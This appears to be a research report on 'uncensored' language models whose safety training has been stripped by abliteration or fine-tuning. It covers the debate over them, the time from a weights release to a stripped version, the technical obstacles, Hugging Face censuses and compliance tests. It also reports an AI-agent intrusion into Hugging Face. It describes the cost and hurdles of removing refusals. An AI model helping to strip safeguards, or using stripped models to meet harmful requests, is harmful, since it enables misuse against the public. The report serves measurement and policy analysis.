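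Hartford also points out that many models would refuse to help write scenes like those in *Game of Thrones*, which is full of unethical acts. He defends erotic role play as legal, whether or not other people approve of it. Some people do use uncensored models for these purposes. 10a Labs classified 92 of 1,643 public applications, or about 6 percent, as sexual role play or storytelling, but this count does not include people who run a model at home.

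The ownership argument doesn't depend on what the user wants to do. Hartford thinks a model on his own computer should answer when he asks, just as his toaster toasts when he wants it to. He holds the user responsible for the results, as with a knife or a car. Weidmann's version is more political. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and told NPR that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". The website for his project, Heretic, similarly invites visitors to "take control of the most important technology of our time".

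Owning a computer is a good reason to be free to change its software, but a weaker reason to publish the changed version for strangers. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...*, published in *Transformer*, Stokel-Walker (2026) grants that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but treats mass distribution as a separate matter. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told him that the models were "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and that their availability to everyone was "not altogether helpful".

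### Political censorship in Chinese models

Chinese models often avoid subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, which gives some makers another reason to edit them. The name of DECCP, one of the tools in Young's 2025 comparison, refers to the Chinese Communist Party.

The number of edited Chinese models is poor evidence of how common this motive is. Their share of new uncensored repositories rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, but 10a Labs attributes the rise to the availability and wide use of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese models make up 61 percent of the original models that huihui-ai edits, while two other prolific accounts work mostly on Western ones.

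Removing refusals also only partly undoes censorship. A model that no longer declines a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre may still give the Chinese government's account of it, if it learned that account in training.

### Security work and the Hugging Face break-in

Security researchers have a practical argument for models that refuse less, because investigating an attack involves the same commands and code as carrying one out. Even Woodward accepts that unrestricted models help professionals look for vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the *Transformer* article. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks.

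A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems at first to support this argument. An autonomous system of AI agents got into part of the company's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

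Hugging Face identifies GLM-5.2 as Z.ai's own open-weight release and mentions no modification, so the model's safety training was apparently intact and did not prevent the analysis. The incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can run themselves, and that some hosted safeguards can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder, but it is not evidence that defenders need models without refusals. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, recommended having a self-hosted model ready, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

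The attack itself is not a clear example of someone misusing a downloaded uncensored model either. Hugging Face did not know at first which model the agents had used, and suggested it might have been a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 give a better reason to remove refusals for security work. The unedited model often refused to carry out a simulated attack even when told the exercise was authorised, and a tester with real authorisation would presumably have met the same refusals.

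### "An answering machine"

Weidmann responds to concerns about misuse by saying that abliteration only "turns a model into an answering machine." He told NPR that criminals use AI models because models are tools. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, but nobody can check this because the models run on private computers. The evidence of misuse in the NPR report is also anecdotal. A member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone planning scam calls, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives.

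Some makers advertise their models for more than answering questions. Stokel-Walker found a GLM-5.3 derivative whose uploader described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Both authorised security testers and extortionists might want such a model.

Hunter worries about the models' tone as well as the information they give. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further. The cheerfulness probably comes from the original model's training to be agreeable, which remains after the refusals are removed. Abliteration itself may add to it, since Fafuła's abliterated models also became more optimistic about share prices.

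Grant Engberson defends such tools in *On Heretic and the Fragile Morality of LLMs*, arguing that they reveal how brittle a model's safety already was and do not make a safe model dangerous. The experiments with fine-tuning and weight edits support his claim about brittleness. But an automatic tool also lets people exploit a weakness they could not have exploited themselves.

Andrew Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He wants a middle course between models that developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, and calls for research on customising models without removing every safeguard. Hadetskyi and colleagues took a step in that direction by trying to remove only refusals about cybersecurity, with uneven results. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told *Transformer* that the potential benefits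 of stripped models do not outweigh the risks, and that makers lose control of a model once they release it.

A compromise could satisfy novelists, people tired of mistaken refusals and many security researchers, but it would not satisfy Hartford or Weidmann, who object to anyone else deciding what a model on their own computer may refuse.

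## How soon after release stripped versions appear

People who want a model without refusals can start removing its safety training as soon as the weights are public. Press reports tend to say that stripped versions appeared "within days", but this could refer to anything from a relabelled file to a working commercial service.

### Four intervals

At least four different waiting times go by the same description:

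- The time to a labelled upload ends when someone publishes a file described as uncensored or abliterated. Nobody has to test the file, and it may still refuse a great deal.
- The time to low refusal ends when a test shows that a version refuses few harmful requests, preferably requests that its maker did not use to calculate the edit. Researchers have no agreed threshold for "few".
- The time to retained ability ends when a test shows that a low-refusal version still performs about as well as the original on ordinary tasks.
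- The time to practical use ends when people can run such a version on hardware they own, or pay a hosted service to run it for them.

Testing and release can happen in either order. A company can sell access to a stripped model before any outsider has tested it, and a laboratory can make a capable model that refuses almost nothing and never release it. For misuse, the important date is when a single version refuses little, works well and is available to ordinary users. Test dates show only the latest that this could have happened, since a version may exist for months before anyone measures it.

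The measured delay also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or from the publication of its weights. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists August 14, 2026 as the release date of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's large open-weight model. Z.ai announced the model and began selling access to it that day, but published the weights two weeks later. The wait for a stripped version was three days from the publication of the weights, but 17 days from the announcement. For the previous model, GLM-5.2, the two counts are the same, because Hugging Face dates the repository's creation to June 16, the day Z.ai announced the model.

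### The record, release by release

For each model, the table gives the time from the public release of the weights to the earliest well-dated evidence of a stripped version. Earlier stripped versions may exist.

| Model and date of weights | Dated evidence | Time elapsed | What it establishes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 18, 2023 | Paper by Lermen and colleagues, October 31, 2023 | 105 days | 0.6% refusals, general knowledge score kept; weights never shared | Strong on behaviour, weak on timing |
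| Llama 3, April 18, 2024 | Labonne's tutorial, *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, June 13, 2024 | 56 days | A public edit that lost ability, most of which further training restored | Maker's own account, few test prompts |
| gpt-oss, August 5, 2025 | Paper by Russinovich and colleagues, early 2026 | about 6 months | Smaller model complied with 93% of requests, often with poor answers | Controlled experiment, weak on timing |
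| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Paper by Hadetskyi and colleagues, July 2026 | about 1 year | 7% refusals on the team's own cybersecurity requests, 51% on public ones | Controlled experiment, mixed result |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Evaluation in April 2026, described by Nexairi Mentis | 2 to 3 months | 5% refusals, nearly all abilities kept | Second-hand account of one test |
| Gemma 4, April 2, 2026 | Test on April 4, 2026 | 2 days | 47% refusals remained | One short run |
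| GLM-5.3, August 28, 2026 | Hosted service, August 31, 2026 | 3 days | Access on sale to a version advertised as not refusing | Good on timing, company's word on behaviour |
| GLM-5.3, August 28, 2026 | Report by Fasano and colleagues, September 29, 2026 | 32 days | 2–12% refusals, science score kept | Controlled test by a competitor |

The table's rows date different events, so they don't show that removal sped up from months to days between 2023 and 2026. Lermen and colleagues spent under $200 on computing, so most of the 105 days probably went on planning the study, testing the model and writing the paper. The year for Kimi K2 likewise reflects when a security company published a study of 24 models, and someone else may have edited the model much earlier. Part of the delay for Llama 3 arose because the technique was only weeks old when Labonne wrote his tutorial.

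OpenAI had already fine-tuned a private version of gpt-oss for harmful work before it released the model's weights.

### Gemma 4 after two days

Google released Gemma 4 on April 2, 2026. On April 4, a tester's 24-minute edit lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 98 to 47 percent, whereas the previous generation's rate fell to 3 percent. Anyone who uploaded the edited Gemma 4 that evening could accurately have labelled it abliterated. A labelled upload would then have appeared two days after release, even though the model still refused nearly half of the harmful requests.

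The gap between the generations is not good evidence that Google's safety training improved. Controlled comparisons have not shown that newer models generally resist editing better, and little can be inferred from a 24-minute attempt about what a longer or different one would achieve. When Young later edited the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, the standard method barely reduced its refusals, while ARA removed nearly all of them. A maker who had an effective method in April could have finished long before one who kept repeating the standard edit.

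Safety training was thoroughly removed from at least one size of Gemma 4. Abliterlitics, a project that compares edited models with their originals, tested 23 published edits of Gemma 4 E4B, a version with 4.5 billion weights. The better ones answered between 94 and 100 percent of harmful prompts with little loss of ability. Another answered only 72 percent and had lost much of its ability. The results don't show how many days it took to achieve low refusal or retained ability, and they can't be applied to the larger Gemma 4 models.

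### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws than the company expected, and Z.ai wanted time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. According to Axios, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. Ordinary customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains, so they could try to trick the hosted model but could not edit it.

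The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion weights, became available on August 27. The full model followed on Hugging Face on August 28, as Cornelißen (2026) reported the next day in *GLM-5.3*. The two dates matter because an altered Flash could be mistakenly recorded as an altered GLM-5.3.

Vonk says modified versions were online within days of the release. One upload is headed "Updated 2026-08-29", a day after the full weights came out, but its maker entered that date, and the heading doesn't show how often the model refuses requests.

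The first hosted service in the record has a clearer launch date. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, launched a stripped GLM-5.3 on Monday. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), published on Thursday, September 3, places the launch on Monday of that week, August 31. Customers therefore had access three days after the weights came out, without special hardware.

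It is less certain how thoroughly the startup removed the refusals. It said it had found and removed the mechanisms behind them and left everything else alone, but its only evidence was its own benchmarks. It also said the model would not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so either the edit left some refusals in place or the company added a filter. *Cybersecurity & Protection* notes that nobody could independently verify that the startup had made the edit itself, and that other altered versions were already public. The startup's main business is hosting, and it could have hosted somebody else's edit.

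Three days was at least enough time. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours to strip GLM-5.3. Split evenly across 16 GPUs, that is

600 / 16 = 37.5 hours

or a day and a half. This assumes that the work divides perfectly, but it leaves room for delays between Friday and Monday.

Makers had also been able to practice on GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture as GLM-5.3 and whose weights had come out 73 days earlier. Anyone who had prepared software to edit GLM-5.2 could have reused much of it for GLM-5.3, and the two-week delay did not change that.

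Outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model itself safer, as Cornelißen points out. A fair test would compare the weights of August 14 with those of August 28, and only Z.ai has both. Anthropic said the released safeguards were not "meaningful", and its own edit removed most refusals, but the August 14 version might have been even easier to strip. The delay more clearly helped defenders with early access, who had two weeks to find and repair flaws before anyone could edit the model. Z.ai never claimed that the protection would last, and it acknowledged at the announcement that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public.

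### What slows removal

Size is the most obvious obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 1,508 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it would take 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. The edit itself needs less memory, because software can change one matrix at a time. A maker needs the hardware mainly to run the model, first to find out what to change and then to check the result. Someone short of money is therefore likely to test less, and may upload an edit that nobody has properly checked.

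An unfamiliar architecture can make even a small model harder to edit. Editing software must identify which matrices write into the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers share. In a mixture of experts, each expert has its own output matrix, and a program written for ordinary models may miss most of them. GLM-5.3 also uses only about 40 billion of its weights, or 5 percent, for any one token, so the maker's sample requests may not activate every expert. Once a programmer adds support for a new design, however, everyone who uses the software benefits.

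Number formats are a third source of delay. Z.ai's official page for *GLM-5.3* lists the weights in an 8-bit format, and OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights already compressed to about 4 bits. If a format allows only values 0.05 apart, and an edit should move a weight from 0.20 to 0.21, saving the result in that format rounds it back to 0.20 and loses that part of the edit. A maker can avoid this by first unpacking the weights to 16 bits, which expands gpt-oss-120b from 61 gigabytes to about 234. Recompressing the finished model is routine. The software company Unsloth posted compressed copies of the original GLM-5.3 the day its weights appeared.

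These obstacles take time and money to overcome, but none of them is specific to removing refusals. A person who wants to run the unmodified GLM-5.3 for bookkeeping needs about as much memory as one who wants to strip it, and both need software that supports its architecture. The obstacles also shrink as hardware gets cheaper and tools improve, even if the model stays the same. Only one maker has to overcome them, because after someone has spent perhaps $1,200 on an edit, other people can copy the file for free.

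Running the copy is still difficult because even the most heavily compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and Cornelißen considers hardware the main barrier. A Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000, could barely load a 467-gigabyte version. Owners of ordinary laptops can't run any version and depend on a hosted service. Cornelißen also argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such a machine could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. This argument is persuasive for tasks that the hosted model would have done anyway, but less so for tasks that its provider would block. A hosted service for a stripped model also removes the hardware barrier.

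### Biases in the record

Most early evidence comes from the models' makers, who want their models to look successful. They often choose the test requests, count the refusals and write the description themselves. Searching for stock phrases can also give badly wrong refusal counts for edited models. A model whose maker claims complete removal on the first day might therefore score closer to the Gemma 4 result in an independent test.

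Upload dates can also be misleading. Hugging Face records when a repository was created, which is harder to fake than a date in a description, but a maker can create a repository early and replace its files later. The site stores files with Git, which also lets users rewrite a project's history. A copy someone else saved at the time, or a news report like those on the hosted GLM-5.3, is better evidence of what was available on a given day.

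Failed attempts leave almost no public record. If ten people edit a new model on its first weekend and one succeeds, the record shows one success after two days. This record fairly measures how soon a stripped version becomes available, but it greatly overstates how easily a typical maker can produce one. Comparisons of published edits have the same weakness. Abliterlitics chose its 23 models by popularity and recency, which favours edits that users liked over abandoned ones.

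Other gaps in the record make removal look slower than it was. People who strip a model for private use have no reason to announce it, and public versions can disappear. When Weidmann's Heretic project deleted its Llama derivatives after Meta's legal notice, it also removed evidence of when they first appeared.

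## Counts of modified models in public repositories

Three research teams have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, with totals ranging from 8,608 to 12,360. The teams covered different periods and used different criteria, so the difference between their totals does not measure growth. Most of the entries in each count are repackaged files, usually compressed copies of another model, so the number of distinct uncensored models is much smaller.

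### Three ways of counting

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj searched for 18 terms in the names, tags and descriptions of models, then removed those that don't generate text. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. By September 9, 2025, these repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though 837 of the repositories had no download figure available.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to include models whose descriptions don't mention missing safeguards. One such description named a training dataset known to contain harmful material, which was enough to suggest that the model was uncensored. The team built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, and linked each one to whatever its maker had derived it from. Every item in the network starts with a list of numbers, *h*, that encodes its description and stated origins.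 The program then calculates a new list for each item,

*h′* = Σ α*Wh*

where the sum covers the item and its neighbours, *W* is a matrix learned in training, and α sets how much each neighbour counts. A classifier uses *h′* to decide whether a model is uncensored, and it put 11,598 models in that category.

This method correctly classified 98.9 percent of the 2,436 models that the team had already labelled, compared with 74.2 percent for keyword matching. However, the labels came from the models' descriptions, not from tests of their behaviour. Keyword searches had also supplied 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates, so the network mostly sorted search results. It could not find unlabelled models that the searches had missed.

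10a Labs searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific makers. It used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results and reject the irrelevant ones, which made up 30 percent. The remaining 12,360 repositories consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

| Census | Uploads covered | Total | Repackaged files |
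|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to July 1, 2025 | 11,598 models | 8,647 compressed models (75%) |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | to September 9, 2025 | 8,608 repositories | at least 4,609 with GGUF files (54%) |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 repositories | 8,164 compressed copies (66%) |

### Why the totals cannot be compared

Lin and colleagues count a model as "uncensored" if it lacks adequate safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. The most downloaded model in their count, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained model that never had safety training. The top ten also includes four older pretrained models (three from the GPT-Neo series and GPT-J) and two unmodified chat models from Mistral AI.

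These seven models had about 72.6 million downloads. The average for the whole census was 15,461 per model, which gives a total of

11,598 × 15,461 ≈ 179 million

so about 40 percent of the downloads were of models that nobody had modified. The broad definition suits a study of cybercrime, since a criminal may not care why a model complies. It makes the total a poor measure of how often people remove safety training.

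Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" may have added models that still refuse harmful requests. 10a Labs defined its category more narrowly, as models whose safety behaviour someone had intentionally modified, but relied on a single classification pass by GPT-5. Nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. If GPT-5 had misclassified 5 percent of the search results, almost 900 repositories would be in the wrong category.

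10a Labs also left out everything uploaded before 2024, while the other two censuses include earlier models. Leaving out compressed files brings the results somewhat closer to a count of distinct models. On that basis, Lin and colleagues identified 2,912 models, of which 1,620 were made by training or fine-tuning, 548 by abliteration and 744 by merging. 10a Labs counted 4,018 originals and merges. Even these figures can't show growth between the two dates, because Lin and colleagues included pretrained models and 10a Labs omitted two years of uploads.

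### Downloads and users

The 43.1 million downloads in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* include repeat downloads, so they overstate how many people downloaded the models. They can also understate how many people use them, since a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. For comparison, a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the time, nearly as many as all the repositories in the census combined.

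Automated downloads particularly inflate the download counts of older models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records and found that outdated software kept fetching pre-2023 models without really using them. One popular program downloaded a small Meta model whenever its developers ran routine tests. Some of the millions of downloads that Lin and colleagues report for GPT-Neo and GPT-J may have a similar cause.

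### Growth before and after Heretic

10a Labs found about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release of Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. In November 2025, Heretic's first month in the data, makers used it for 132 originals, or 55.5 percent of that month's total. Its share was 54 percent in early 2026.

Heretic does not account for the whole increase. If it produced 54 percent of the 338 originals a month, other methods produced about 155, still well above the earlier average of 89. Some of these could be Heretic models whose descriptions don't name the tool. Output was also growing before Heretic existed, so by the end of those 22 months it was higher than the average. In the census by Lin and colleagues, which includes copies, the number of new models a month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Growth seemed to slow in the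 middle of 2025, which Sokhansanj thought was consistent with fewer notable new models to modify.

The growth may look larger than it was because older models have had more time to be deleted. A census counts only the repositories that still exist when the researchers search, so a model uploaded in early 2024 and deleted a year later is missing from the count for the month it was uploaded.

Heretic's users also published more models each, averaging 4.6 compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tune on data without refusals. Just under half of Heretic's users published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people using fine-tuning methods. Heretic's users reached their higher average even though the tool had been available for only a few months.

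Weidmann, who developed Heretic, gave an early count under the username -p-e-w-. He wrote that people had published more than 1,300 Heretic models in the first three months, and that these made up over a third of all abliterated models ever published. His figure includes compressed copies, so it is not comparable with 10a Labs' count of originals. He was also promoting a new version of the tool when he gave it.

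According to the NPR report carried by WYSU, Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". The July figure covers more labels, so the difference between the two counts doesn't show how many models were added in those two months. Both counts are far below 10a Labs' total for March, which came from a much wider search. The tenfold rise since 2024 is strong evidence that more people publish models under the name "abliterated", but some of it may come from people using a new word for an older practice.

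### Many makers, few repackagers

10a Labs divides the accounts behind these models into makers, who remove the safety behaviour, and repackagers, who convert the modified models into compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. It found almost as many repackagers (at least 1,011) as makers, and only 24 percent of the makers also repackaged. The repackagers get the modified models from public repositories, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they coordinate with the makers.

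The original modified models come from a fairly wide range of accounts, with 22 accounts making 31 percent of them. Production of compressed copies is more concentrated. Three accounts made 52 percent of the copies: mradermacher made 2,905 (36 percent), Triangle104 made 936, and RichardErkhov made 364. The owner of the RichardErkhov account describes himself as part of "Team mradermacher", so two of the three accounts may belong to one operation that made 40 percent of the copies.

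Mradermacher takes public requests, which have generated roughly 3,000 discussions, and handles them with partly automated software. Popular demand can therefore determine which models get copied. Triangle104 picked models whose names or metadata contained words associated with uncensoring. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and included uncensored ones only incidentally.

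There are about 2.4 compressed copies for every original (8,164 / 3,471), but they are unevenly distributed. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, or more than nine for each. Without huihui-ai, the average is

(8,164 − 1,800) / (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9

and many originals may have no copies at all.

Downloads are even more concentrated than copies. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the top five accounts served 60.6 percent of recorded downloads, and the top 20 served 85.8 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the first figure to the top 5 percent of accounts. This must be an error, because 5 percent of the 1,303 accounts is 65 accounts, and their share can't be smaller than that of the top 20.

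The share of downloads that went to compressed (quantized) models is less clear. Sokhansanj estimated it at 10.1 percent, or about 4.3 million downloads. But the account mradermacher alone had 9.2 million, and 10a Labs classes it as a repackager. The estimate depends on how uploaders labelled their files, so it probably misses many quantized models.

### What this means for takedowns

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply, because the copies stay online, and that acting against a few repackagers would affect far more of it. This was partly tested after the census, when Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, taking 11 percent of the counted copies off the site. 10a Labs maintains that further copies of them survive. Even if some don't, other accounts may have converted the same originals, and anyone can convert an original again while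 it remains online.

The concentration figures also don't show how many models would become unavailable if a large repackager's repositories, such as mradermacher's 2,905, were removed. That depends on how many of those models have copies under other accounts.

The resistance to enforcement that 10a Labs describes applies mainly to removing repositories one at a time. Hugging Face hosts both the originals and most of the known copies. 10a Labs could identify the underlying model's country of origin from names and metadata for all but 6.3 percent of the repositories. Hugging Face could use the same information to find many of the copies of a model it had decided to remove. The site's "Not-For-All-Audiences" warning label would be less useful, since Lin and colleagues found it on only 16.5 percent of the models in their census.

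Hugging Face has acted more narrowly. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 described as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the same maker still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code, but a maker can remove a model's refusals without either purpose. The company did not explain why it removed one model and left similar ones up.

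Some users are preparing for wider removals. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that shares models over BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central site. Hugging Face could not remove models from such an archive. On November 30, 2026, the archive listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated. All the Hugging Face repositories they came from were still online the next day, so the archive did not yet hold any model that had been taken down.

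### Model families and countries of origin

About half the models in the two 2025 censuses belong to Meta's Llama family. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* attributes 4,386 of 8,608 repositories to it, and Lin and colleagues found the Llama architecture in 2,820 of the 5,294 models that came with a configuration file. The second count may include models that don't derive from Meta's, because other developers can build models on Llama's design.

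10a Labs traced 57 percent of its repositories to Western models and 38 percent to Chinese ones, with the rest from other countries or of unknown origin. Llama makes up 52 percent of the identifiable Western group, and Alibaba's Qwen makes up 80 percent of the Chinese group. This gives the two families almost equal shares of the whole:

- Llama: 0.57 × 0.52 ≈ 30 percent
- Qwen: 0.38 × 0.80 ≈ 30 percent

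Google's Gemma and Mistral AI's models follow with about 10 and 9 percent. Llama's share is lower here partly because 10a Labs left out 2022 and 2023, before Qwen became a common choice. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows the same shift within one census. Qwen's share rose from 16.6 percent of the repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1 percent of those created afterwards, while Gemma's rose from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. In 10a Labs' census, the Chinese share of new uploads stayed between 43 and 51 percent after its peak in the second quarter of 2025.

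Microsoft's Phi models, by contrast, fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent. Sokhansanj suggests that their safeguards may be harder to remove. But a lack of interest in Phi could also explain the decline, and at least one uncensored Phi model exists, which Ma and colleagues used in their merging experiments.

Most people who modify models choose ones they can run themselves. In 10a Labs' census, 41 percent of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the most common size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8 billion. The versions of GLM-5.3 without safety training that attract press attention are therefore far from typical.

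### Uncensored models and the rest of the hub

Uncensored models are a small share of the models on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were about 0.4 percent of the more than two million models on the site at the time. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports 100,576 new public models in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. The 2025 total averages about 95,000 a month, and even the post-Heretic rate of 338 originals a month is less than 0.4 percent of that. By late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models.

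The share of downloads was larger. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads across Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, so Sokhansanj's 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models would be about 2 percent. This figure is probably too high, because Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, while Sokhansanj used Hugging Face's public totals. But only about a fifth of Hugging Face downloads in 2025 were of text-generation models, and the rest were of image, speech and other models. Uncensored models must therefore have a considerably larger share of text-model downloads than of all downloads.

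Other features of the uncensored models are common across the hub. In the study by Longpre and colleagues, three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22 percent of recent downloads. One of them, mlx-community, is also the fourth-largest repackager of uncensored models. Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of downloads of recent models, slightly more than American developers, who received 15.8 percent. The Chinese share can't be compared directly with 10a Labs' 38 percent, because one study counts a Qwen model modified by a hobbyist as Chinese and the other counts it as the hobbyist's own.

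Individual uncensored models can still be very popular. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's models page included a compressed derivative of Qwen3.8 27B labelled "Heretic" and "Uncensored". Its listed download count was 1.73 million, compared with 7.52 million for Alibaba's original.

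## Tests of published derivatives against their originals

The censuses of Hugging Face rely mostly on uploaders' descriptions of their models. To learn how a model behaves, someone has to run it on harmful requests and classify the answers, and researchers have done this for only a small fraction of the models counted. The uncensored models they tested usually complied far more often than safety-trained ones. It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the modifications, because some tests compared derivatives with unrelated models.

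### How often uncensored models comply

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and 5 unmodified ones. He used a script to choose modified models that covered the main families, favouring large and recent versions that could run locally, so they are not a random sample. He had DeepSeek R1 draft harmful requests, then edited them by hand into a final set of 50. He avoided the best-known public test sets because the modified models' makers might have used them when removing refusals. All but three of the requests were written without jailbreak tricks.

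GPT-5 sorted the answers into six categories. Full and partial compliance counted as compliance, and everything else, including gibberish and errors, counted as non-compliance. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 percent. To check these labels, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers himself and chose the same category as GPT-5 for 298 of them. He was the only human labeller, so the check doesn't show whether another person would have labelled the answers the same way.

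Compliance had no clear relation to size. A model with about 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. With only 50 requests, however, the standard error for a model that complies 80 percent of the time is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

or almost 6 percentage points, so many places in the ranking could change with a different set of requests. The models also differed in family and in how their makers had modified them, and 20 are too few to separate those influences from size.

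The most compliant model was a merge that answered nearly everything. One of its component models, also tested, refused more often. Several others among the most compliant had been both abliterated and further fine-tuned.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test to validate the classifier behind their census. They drew 12 uncensored models at random for each of four methods (fine-tuning, abliteration, merging and compression) and added the models these came from, for a total of 84 uncensored and 22 safety-trained models. Each model got 55 requests covering 11 kinds of harm. The uncensored models answered without a stock refusal phrase 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 23.1 percent for the safety-trained models. GPT-4o also rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.24 for the uncensored models and 1.94 for the safety-trained ones. A second judge model gave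 similar ratings.

Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism organisation, included two stripped models in a mid-2026 pilot test of 27 models. The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests for help with terrorism. The other models did not always refuse either. Only 57 percent of all answers were full refusals, and another 15 percent began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the testers gave research, rather than an intention to cause harm, as the reason for the same technical request.

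### Differences between kinds of request

In Sokhansanj's test, compliance rose especially steeply for harmful instructions, such as designing a phishing scam, from almost zero in the unmodified models to over 75 percent in the modified ones. It rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content, perhaps because people who uncensor models concentrate on other refusals. Unmodified models already complied fairly often with some requests that conflict with Chinese rules, such as those on social stability or the labelling of deepfakes, which left less room for an increase. Because the 50 requests covered five categories and three regulatory regions, some comparisons rest on only a few questions.

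Lin and colleagues also found large differences. Their uncensored models answered 89.0 percent of requests about malware, 53.3 percent of requests for hateful, insulting or violent content, and only 39.8 percent of requests for adult content. The last figure is surprising because the descriptions of thousands of models in their census mention sexual content or erotic role play.

The harm ratings suggest that phrase matching produced part of this pattern. On the hateful and violent requests, the uncensored models' answers had an average rating of 4.47. Even if every answer without a refusal phrase had received the maximum of 5, the 46.7 percent that counted as refusals must have averaged at least

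(4.47 − 0.533 × 5) / 0.467 ≈ 3.9

A real refusal would score about 1, so many of these "refusals" were probably harmful answers that contained a refusal phrase. The same calculation for all 11 kinds of harm gives a minimum of 2.5, so the overall figure of 69.3 percent is probably too low. Both results assume that the judge rated every answer, including the apparent refusals.

### Why the original matters

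Safety-trained models differ widely in how often they comply with requests, even before anyone modifies them. One of Sokhansanj's five unmodified models, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, complied with 39 percent of requests, while the other four averaged about 14 percent. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, reports that an unmodified Mistral 7B chat model complied with roughly 70 percent of a set of harmful requests. A derivative of that model that complied with 80 percent would look thoroughly uncensored in a ranking, although the modification had added only about ten percentage points.

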